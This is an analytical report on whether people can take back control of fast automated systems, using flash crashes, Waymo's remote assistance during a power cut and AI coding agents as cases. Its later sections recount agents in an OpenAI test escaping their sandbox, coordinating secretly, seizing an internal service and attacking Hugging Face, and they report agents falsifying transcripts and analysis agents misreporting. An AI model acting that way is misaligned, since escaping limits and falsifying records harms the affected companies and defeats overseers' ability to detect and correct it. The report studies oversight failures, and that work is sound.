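The futures market steadied after a halt too short for anyone to understand what was happening, while the share market needed about a quarter of an hour of human checking. The important difference may be that the futures halt stopped everyone trading the E-Mini, whereas each firm's pause stopped only that firm.

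### Halts, price bands and limits on orders

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms", brief halts that would give markets time to restore order (*Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*). In June 2010 the SEC approved the first such halts for individual shares. If a share moved by 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

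Under this rule, a single mistaken trade at an absurd price could trigger a halt. Since 2013 the exchanges have instead used price bands, which prevent such trades. The band is centred on the average price over the last five minutes. For shares in large companies it normally extends 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. Bands are wider for smaller companies and, for some shares, near the end of the day.

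| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | An order would exceed the broker's preset limits on credit, capital, price or size, or looks like a duplicate | The broker's system blocks the order |
| Price band | A trade would take place outside the band | The trade can't happen |
| Pause in one share | The best price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Trading in the share stops for five minutes |
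| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, below the previous day's close | Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes, except late in the day |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |

Of the safeguards in the table, pre-trade limits and price bands act on each order without depending on a person. The 15 seconds at the edge of the band give programs, and people who have already decided what to do, enough time to send new orders. Five minutes is enough for a firm to check its data and its position in one share. None of these times seems to be based on a measurement of how long traders need.

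The pre-trade limits come from the rule that Knight broke. It requires brokers to automatically block orders that exceed the limits, review their controls every year and have the chief executive certify them. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the incident, but the reviews behind it had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Brokers set their own limits, within reason, so the protection depends on how well they anticipate what might go wrong.

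### Whether a halt hastens the selling

If traders expect trading to halt once prices fall by a certain amount, those who want to sell also have a reason to do it before then, which pushes prices towards that threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, the prospect of a halt lowers prices, makes them more volatile near the threshold and raises the chance of reaching it.

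On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes whenever an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the rest of the day at 7%. The index fell 5% that same day, and reached 7% within a few minutes of trading resuming. It hit both thresholds again on 7 January, when the market was open for about a quarter of an hour in all, and regulators suspended the system that night. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who still held shares after the halt had to expect the closure, and 15 minutes of thinking could well have led traders to decide to sell.

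The American experience has been better. In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index never reached the second threshold of 13%, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and other firms found that the halts had worked as intended, though the exchanges run the system they were judging.

Halting individual shares can also cause problems. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. Many were in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price in line with the value of its shares by buying the fund and selling the shares, or the reverse. They couldn't do this safely while the fund or some of its shares were halted, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

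Researchers can't observe what a market would have done without the halt, so most of this evidence is suggestive at best. It seems fairly clear that a halt should cover everything whose prices depend on one another, and that a second threshold close to the first is dangerous. It is much less clear how long a halt should last.

### Price jumps faster than a person can react

Some crashes are over before anyone could press a button. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for them in share prices recorded to the thousandth of a second on several US exchanges from 2006 to 2011. They reported the search in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), which became a journal article in 2013 titled *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

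The researchers counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8%, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 such events shorter than 1.5 seconds, or more than ten per trading day across the market. The events changed abruptly in character and became much more frequent below about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for spikes. The researchers noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to see that her king is in danger.

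Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. In their model, programs that must act within a fraction of a second can use only simple strategies. There are few of these, so many programs do the same thing at once and the price jumps.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined such events in the four most volatile months of the same period and traced about two thirds of them to orders that sweep through the offers on several exchanges at once. They blamed market rules and the splitting of trade between exchanges. In their account, one large order that meets too few buyers can cause a crash without many programs acting together. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares events from 2007 and 2008 with others from 2014 and 2021, also mentions human traders as a possible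 cause and describes the mechanisms as controversial.

A person can start a half-second price fall with one badly judged order, so the speed of a fall doesn't show that only machines were involved. But the dispute is about how these events begin, and nobody in it suggests that a person could step in before they end. Trading at this speed is hard even to watch. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots the trades in one company, Suncor, during half a second of an ordinary day. The delay between a trade and its appearance in the system-wide record varied, and trades made at different moments were sometimes reported together, so a person who could follow the record at full speed would still have seen some trades late.

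Price bands stop the largest of these jumps, but a fall of 0.8% is well within a 5% band, so most of the jumps probably don't trigger one. Some exchanges have slowed trading slightly. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which limits how far the fastest programs can profit from out-of-date prices. The delay would have to be thousands of times longer for a person to make use of it.

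## Waymo in the San Francisco power cut: a few remote workers and many cars

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, usually leave people more time to step in than a stock market price jump, which can be over before anyone presses a button. A car that can't tell what to do can wait for advice. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this can fail. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area, and its remote workers had to tell them whether they could safely cross junctions with dead traffic lights. The question was easy to answer, but too many requests arrived at once.

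### What the remote workers do

Waymo calls this service remote assistance. A worker gives the car information or advice, and the car's software does all the driving. Waymo described the steps in a February 2026 letter answering questions from Senator Edward Markey. When the software meets something ambiguous, it sends a request and keeps control of the car. A dispatching system passes the request to an available worker trained in that kind of question. The worker looks at the scene and replies with advice, which the software can reject. The worker is then available to other cars.

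The questions Waymo's cars send to remote workers range from whether the car is clean to which path it could take round an obstacle. Nobody watches a car between requests, so a worker starts each one knowing nothing about the scene, much like a driver who looks up from a phone. Waymo says a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software usually settles the question itself before the reply arrives.

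Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its workers have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but they had used it only in training. Tesla allows its remote workers to drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the numbers. About 70 remote assistance workers are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars:

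3,000 cars ÷ 70 workers ≈ 43 cars per worker

This ratio is rough because some of the cars are parked or charging, and some of the 70 workers belong to a team that handles collisions and talks to the police. The figures also date from two months after the power cut. Whether 43 cars are too many for one worker depends on how often the cars send requests, which all seven companies refused to tell the senator.

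### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers cross in the order they arrive, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check out of caution in its early days, and that it had worked in smaller power cuts.

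Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for some hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to call cars back because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to remote workers rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. The cars were designed to wait for a reply, so some of them stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or sending them back to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

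Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, about two per car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and firefighters, police or other emergency workers moved two. A judge at the commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's answer gave no durations.

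Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings probably went well. But SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transport authority, reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and that an ambulance was held up for 40 minutes. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with the hotline Waymo runs for firefighters and police. Dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The power cut had therefore also caused a queue on the hotline that people needed to get the cars out of the way.

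### How long a remote worker needs

Waymo doesn't publish how long its workers spend on each kind of request, but researchers have timed volunteers on similar tasks. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (Nick, Käppler and Deml, 2026), 18 people received requests from an automated car that had met an obstacle. They watched a video from the car and looked at a map of the road, then told the car what to do by classifying the obstacle (for example, as a static object), drawing a path round it, or tapping points for the car to follow.

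| Method | Average time from accepting the request to answering |
|---|---|
| Classify the obstacle | 28 seconds |
| Draw a path | 34 seconds |
| Tap points on the road | 36 seconds |

The differences between the methods were not statistically significant. People got faster during the session, partly because each of them saw the same six scenes three times. The researchers did not score whether the answers were safe. A worker who only has to confirm that a traffic light is dark may well need less than 28 seconds, so Waymo's "matter of seconds" is plausible for that question when few requests are coming in.

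In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the San Francisco case. A simulated driverless shuttle bus had stopped at a busy junction because it had lost its data link with the traffic light. The 37 participants watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, waited for a gap and pressed a button to let the bus turn left. Each trial took one to two minutes, including the wait for a gap.

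In half of the trials, fog cut visibility to 25 metres. In fog, participants rated their situation awareness lower, left smaller distances to oncoming vehicles and caused more collisions. Yet they took no longer to decide, like drivers who steer before checking the mirror. When the screen marked other road users with boxes, there were fewer collisions, although people took slightly longer to press the button. A company that judges its remote workers only by how fast they answer could miss this problem. Waymo measures both how correct the answers are and how long they take.

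Waymo's software can reject bad advice from a remote worker, but it does not always do so. According to Markey's report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

### How the queue grows

A student project at Iowa State University, shown in *NAVI Research Poster* (2025), treats remote assistance as a queue, with the workers as servers and the cars' requests as jobs. Two rates determine what happens. Requests arrive at some number a minute, and the workers can clear

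number of workers ÷ minutes per request

Waymo keeps its request rate secret, so the numbers in this example are invented, except for the 70 workers. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds and 300 arrive every minute.

requests cleared = 70 ÷ 0.5 = 140 a minute

growth of the backlog = 300 − 140 = 160 a minute

backlog after ten minutes = 160 × 10 = 1,600 requests

wait for a new request = 1,600 ÷ 140 ≈ 11.4 minutes

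Each worker still answers a request in 30 seconds, and the requests are no harder than before. The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 100 a minute, the workers answer only 40 more than arrive each minute and need another 40 minutes to clear the queue.

The time per request matters as much as the number of workers. The table gives the wait for a request that arrives after ten minutes, with 70 workers on duty throughout.

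| Requests a minute | Wait at 30 seconds per request | Wait at 60 seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hardly any | 4.3 minutes |
| 150 | 0.7 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| 300 | 11.4 minutes | 32.9 minutes |

Remote staff who easily handle 100 requests a minute can fall behind without any increase in requests if each one takes twice as long, for example because the streets are dark and crowded.

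This arithmetic overstates the delay in one respect, because it assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. A car waiting for a reply presumably doesn't send the same request again, so the queue can't grow much beyond the number of cars. If all 829 cars in the area had been waiting at once for 70 workers who took 30 seconds per request, the last car would have got its reply after about six minutes. Some cars would also have resolved the problem without help and left the queue. But a few minutes is long enough for a car to block a junction, and other traffic can then trap it even after the reply arrives.

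### One cause for every car

Companies can staff such a service for average demand because the cars' problems are usually unrelated. Suppose that 2,000 robotaxis are driving in a city and each has a 1 in 20 chance of sending a request in any given minute. They would send an average of 100 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about 10 if their problems are independent. Workers who can clear 140 a minute could handle four standard deviations above the average, which chance alone would almost never exceed. In a larger fleet, the total varies less relative to its size, so the company needs less spare capacity per car.

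In a power cut, the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. If it raises every car's chance of requesting help in a given minute to 3 in 20, the average jumps to 300 requests a minute, and a large fleet offers no protection because all the cars are reacting to the same thing. Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day and from projected trips and mileage, which should work well until something happens that the records don't contain. A mobile network failure or a faulty software update could have the same effect, and a person who supervises many AI agents faces the same problem.

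Keeping enough workers for the worst day would be expensive, because most of them would have nothing to do on other days. A company therefore has a reason to keep few spare workers.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in pictures from that evening were also blocking other robotaxis, so somebody might have to free particular cars before others could move. Remote workers who take the next request from a pool deal with one car at a time, so they are badly placed to see this and probably also to notice that the requests have a common cause. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge began. That decision was the human takeover, and it required someone to understand the state of the whole fleet. Answering requests from individual cars correctly, however many there were, would not have provided that understanding.

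### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo's changes mostly reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests about dark traffic lights. One person's decision then affects every car in the region, so a wrongly marked area would mislead them all, with fewer individual checks to catch the mistake. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which should shorten the 55 minutes. It says it is better able to add staff in a major incident, but at a city hearing in March 2026 its representative could not say how many people it had added.

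Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, says in its letter to Markey that it tracks how busy its remote workers are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. This is the more general remedy because it limits the queue whatever the cause of the requests, provided that the company acts before the cars are stuck.

California's utilities commission took up the power cut in an existing review of its robotaxi rules, and asked Waymo what had caused the stoppages and what it had done to prevent more. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in that review. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, requires robotaxi companies, from July 2026, to run a phone line on which firefighters and police can reach a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher on 20 December waited more than a hundred times as long. The limit applies only to this phone line, so a company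 could meet it while its cars were still waiting for remote advice.

At the hearing, San Francisco's fire and emergency departments also wanted Waymo to connect its software to their notices telling people to avoid an area, but its representative would not commit to that. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

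Waymo says that a car that loses contact with remote assistance, as might happen if an earthquake cut the mobile network, can drive on and find a place to pull over. In December the connection worked but the replies were late, so cars waited in the road. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that it treats a lost connection and a late reply the same way. If nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway. With a rule like that, a long queue of requests would still delay Waymo's passengers, but fewer cars would wait in junctions.

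## Taking work back from AI agents

Someone who takes work back from an AI agent has to understand much more than a Waymo remote worker, who answers one question about one car while the software keeps driving. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a many-step task on its own, for example by editing files and running commands. It may work for hours before anyone looks at the result, and the person who does must understand it well enough to approve, correct or finish it. Opening the files takes seconds, so almost all of the delay is awareness recovery time. Most of the evidence comes from programming.

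### Twice as much code for each reviewer

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into shared code. A colleague reads it and approves it or asks for corrections. A programmer who wrote the change by hand already understands it before the review, but when an agent wrote it, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to reviews at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company supplied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but none of its employees took part in the analysis. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and used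 colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months to account for company-wide trends.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, though some of their stricter methods give lower estimates.

| Measure | Early in the study | By the end |
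|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median length of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The percentages understate how much code nobody read. If the 89% still held in early 2025, when the growth in volume starts, then

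growth in pull requests without human review = 3.1 × 32% ÷ 11% ≈ 9

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a limit on how much unfamiliar code a person will examine closely, though reviewers may also have thought most of the new changes needed no comment. About half of all pull requests were already approved without comment before the increase, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

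The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code is to maintain. Code can also work well for a long time without anyone understanding it. That matters when the code fails and someone has to repair it without the agent or check the agent's repair.

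This company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so other companies may see smaller changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that publish AI software. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. But for contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted open-source pull requests closed without any explicit review. About two thirds of them came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and reviewers approved these faster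 and with less scrutiny than contributions from core members.

### What people understand of code they didn't write

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested understanding directly. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn on a 5×5 board. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the student's files or a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so the chatbot group had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew that a test would follow.

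The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets they were shown. They had to recognise which elements it contained, explain what a snippet was for, and predict how the page would behave if a snippet changed. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their page, with only the chatbot to help.

Students with the agent finished the first page faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large gap by the usual convention. The gap appeared in three of the four types of question, the exception being predictions about changes. In the extension task, which they did without the agent, these students were no faster and scored only slightly higher, although they started from better pages. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of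 the first page, the agent group did worse. That adjustment is debatable because the agent had affected that quality, but even the unadjusted result shows that most of the agent's advantage had gone once the students had to work without it.

Beginners with the agent produced pages as good as those of experienced students but understood them less well. A working page therefore doesn't show that its author could repair it, just as steady lane-keeping doesn't show that a driver knows what is behind her. Students who pasted the task description into the agent and accepted its edits automatically tended to understand least. But they may also have been the least interested, and the study can't separate the effect of interest from the effect of how they used the agent.

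The experiment used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The students understood simpler code better, so a better agent might help by writing clearer code, but it would also leave them less to do. The chatbot group had AI help too, so the experiment can't measure how far either kind of assistance falls short of working alone. The students also went straight from one task to the next, whereas a programmer who returns to an agent's code after three months would have forgotten much of what the students still knew.

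The closest earlier work measured whether people learn new skills, rather than whether they understand a particular piece of code. Balepur and colleagues cite evidence that AI tools built to finish tasks harm such learning, including *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), a randomised study by the Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so the finding doesn't favour its own product.

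*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside programming. Participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for simulated AI help only in the second. Those who asked for help did worse in the third phase, and people asked more often when help cost them less. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may reflect who asked rather than the effect of the help. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose skills they already had, but these participants may never acquire them, which makes them more like the co-pilots of flight 447, who had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude.

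### Nobody has timed the return

Researchers have timed drivers taking back control from automation in well over a hundred experiments. There seems to be no comparable experiment that measures how long people need to understand an AI agent's half-finished task when they take it over.

In *Handoff Debt* (2026), three AI models took over programming work from other agents that had been interrupted at 181 points in 75 tasks. Each model took over at every point with four different views of the earlier work, which made 2,172 attempts, all by machines. *Switch-SWE* (2026) also tests only machines, comparing agents that work on a repair without interruption with agents that switch between several unfinished ones. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) studied 19 people as they supervised coding agents on tasks from their own projects. Each task took about 40 minutes, so nobody came back to work that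 had gone on for hours without them.

An experiment by Becker and colleagues in 2025, which *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises, gives a partial idea of how much time people need to take work back from AI. Software developers thought an AI tool had cut the time they needed for their tasks by 20%, but it had lengthened it by 19%. They accepted less than 44% of the code it generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. These developers worked alongside the tool throughout. Tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% is out of date, but developers may still misjudge how much time AI saves them. Participants in the driving experiments also misjudged how ready they were, and a developer who underestimates how long it takes to check AI code will probably allow too little time for it.

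AI agents still often need a person's help to finish long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the last six months, over half of its researchers' successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range involved at least one intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would have needed, not how long the agent ran. The figures are the company's own, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon's work, so the percentage doesn't show how long people took to catch up.

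The same post allows a rough estimate of how much time people have for catching up. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If its researchers did nothing all day except follow their agents, they would have

60 minutes ÷ 3.1 ≈ 19 minutes for each hour of agent work

They also have meetings, experiments and code of their own, so the real figure must be much lower. Many run several agents at once, and when two agents need help at the same time, one has to wait, as Waymo's cars did during the power cut.

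### From 11 July to 26 August

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this; they were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. People at two companies had to work out what was happening. The dates come mostly from OpenAI's August technical report.

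| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a test of OpenAI's own models, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Responders find that agents have gained control of an internal service, and take it offline. |
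| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI's staff to another run of the same test. |
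| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports. |

Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew whose agents were carrying it out. Knight Capital could likewise have cut off its order program without knowing why it was losing $10 million a minute. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That is a long time for an attack by machines, and this one began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its improvements that a serious warning now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend probably delayed its response.

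OpenAI had more information but was slower to understand it. On 27 June its responders saw the unusual activity and correctly traced it to the test. In Endsley's terms, they had reached the first level of situation awareness and part of the second, but they didn't foresee where the activity would lead. After the second alert they fixed the weaknesses they had found, and two days later the tests were running again. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents could have stopped the tests, but OpenAI writes that they had not understood the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating.

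OpenAI reached its conclusion nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the first alert. It's easy to judge this too harshly in hindsight, because a company that tests its models' hacking skills must expect odd network activity during the tests, and an alert that traces back to a test can look like a solved problem. But OpenAI says some early signals could have led to a faster response.

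### Reading 70,000 messages

OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

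Suppose that a person needs 30 seconds for each message or file:

70,000 × 30 seconds = 2,100,000 seconds ≈ 583 hours

Reading the board's messages would take one person more than 14 weeks at 40 hours a week. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours between them, about a quarter of what they would need. Keeping up with the board while it was active, from the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, would have taken about five people reading around the clock. Messages peaked on 11 July, so five readers would have fallen behind just when the attack began.

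Thirty seconds is an assumption, and probably too short, because some of the files were long and the messages were hard to interpret without knowing what the agents had been doing. That information was in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each transcript had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

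The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in credits provided by OpenAI. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators struggled to check that too. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The investigators took some time to notice such errors and expect that others remain. They also misread some things themselves. They first thought the word PHASEONE on the message board meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

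GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no specific case of the model lying but couldn't rule it out. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have made the agents' conduct look more innocent than it was. METR still thinks a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

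Hugging Face had a smaller version of the same problem. Its log of the attack held more than 17,000 events, which would take one person about 142 hours to read at 30 seconds each. The company used AI to analyse the log and estimates that this took hours instead of days, but it has published no comparison. The first models it tried refused the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff switched to a model they could run themselves. Anyone who plans to rely on AI in an emergency should check beforehand whether it will do the work.

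### No takeover request and no deadline

Drivers in the takeover experiments heard a chime, and the autopilot's disconnection on flight 447 set off an alarm. An AI agent may stop and ask for help, but it may not do so when a person ought to step in. The alerts at OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July warned of suspicious activity on a network. None was a request to take over the test, and the staff who received the first one decided that nobody needed to. The test environment didn't use the automatic review system from OpenAI's products. OpenAI later ran that system on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

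A driver also has a time budget that ends at the cones. For the code that He and colleagues studied, there was no clear point at which it became too late to take the work back, because there was no single pull request that somebody had to read. A deadline comes later, for example when a service fails at night and the programmer on call has to repair a part that no person has ever read. By then the unread code may represent months of work. Programmers could have learned it gradually while nothing was urgent, but it is easy to put that off without a deadline.

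The record of what agents did makes up for some of this. A driver can't replay the ten seconds before a takeover request, and the captain of flight 447 had no time to ask what he had missed. But people can use agents' code, messages and transcripts to reconstruct events weeks later, as accident investigators do with a flight recorder. Agents can tamper with the record, however. METR estimates that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it can't be sure it would have caught a more skilful one. METR's report came out 44 days after the attack ended, early enough to help prevent another attack but too late to help stop that one.

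## Whether people can re-enter an operation that runs at machine speed

METR's investigators published their account of the attack on Hugging Face six weeks after it ended, working from a record that was no longer changing. Someone who re-enters an operation has to understand it while it is still running, soon enough to affect what happens next. There is a short argument that nobody can do this at machine speed.

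### The argument and its weakest premise

Premise 1: A person who re-enters an operation needs at least seconds, and often minutes, to understand it.

Premise 2: An operation at machine speed changes materially in less time than that.

Premise 3: An understanding that is out of date by the time the person reaches it cannot guide action.

Conclusion: Re-entry into an operation at machine speed fails.

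There is good evidence that people are slow to understand a situation. Volunteers needed about 7 seconds of video to count the cars around them and about 28 seconds to classify an obstacle for an automated car. Designers of nuclear plants often allow operators half an hour.

The premise about fast change is true by definition, because an operation runs at machine speed only if it changes materially before a person can understand it. We need evidence only to show which operations fit the definition. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that share trading does. Operations that take hours or days can fit it too. If AI agents rewrite a program every few hours, a programmer who needs two days to understand it can't keep up either.

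The weakest premise is that a person cannot act on an outdated understanding, because the information that changes quickly is often not the information they need. At Knight Capital, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so every figure on the screen was out of date before anyone had read it. But the cause, an obsolete function that was running again, stayed the same for 45 minutes, so a correct diagnosis in the tenth minute would still have been correct in the thirtieth.

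Knight's staff failed because they took too long while the firm lost about $10 million a minute. The captain of flight 447 returned to a stall that lasted until the crash, and he also ran out of time to recognise it. These cases support a different argument against re-entry, that a person can understand the situation correctly but only after the damage is done. Some remedies for outdated knowledge don't help people understand any sooner.

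### A model of awareness that goes stale

The following model is an illustration made for this report, and nobody has tested it. Let S be the share of the relevant facts about an operation that a person has right at a given moment. She picks up missing facts at a rate r, and the facts she knows go out of date at a rate c:

dS/dt = r(1 − S) − cS

Her awareness settles where gains and losses are equal:

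r(1 − S) = cS, so S = r/(r + c)

The average time before a fact goes out of date is 1/c. If nothing changes, c is zero and her awareness climbs to 100% along an exponential curve like those Lu and colleagues fitted to their video experiment. Their curves give an r of about 0.33 per second for six cars and 0.82 for four.

| c (per second) | Average life of a fact | Awareness settles at, with r = 0.33 | Awareness settles at, with r = 0.82 |
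|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 30 seconds | 91% | 96% |
| 0.33 | 3 seconds | 50% | 71% |
| 3.3 | 0.3 seconds | 9% | 20% |

Watching for longer doesn't raise these ceilings. If she starts with no awareness, then after t seconds she has

S(t) = r/(r + c) · (1 − e^(−(r + c)t))

With r at 0.33 and c at 3.3, she gets within 3% of her ceiling in the first second. From then on, she knows about 9% of the facts, although which facts she knows keeps changing.

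The ceiling depends only on the ratio of c to r, so an operation can outrun people at a leisurely pace if it is hard enough to understand. In the estimates that Swain and Guttmann made for nuclear control rooms, the chance that a team has not diagnosed an event falls tenfold every ten minutes between the tenth and the thirtieth minute. This corresponds to a rate of

ln 10 ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 0.004 per second

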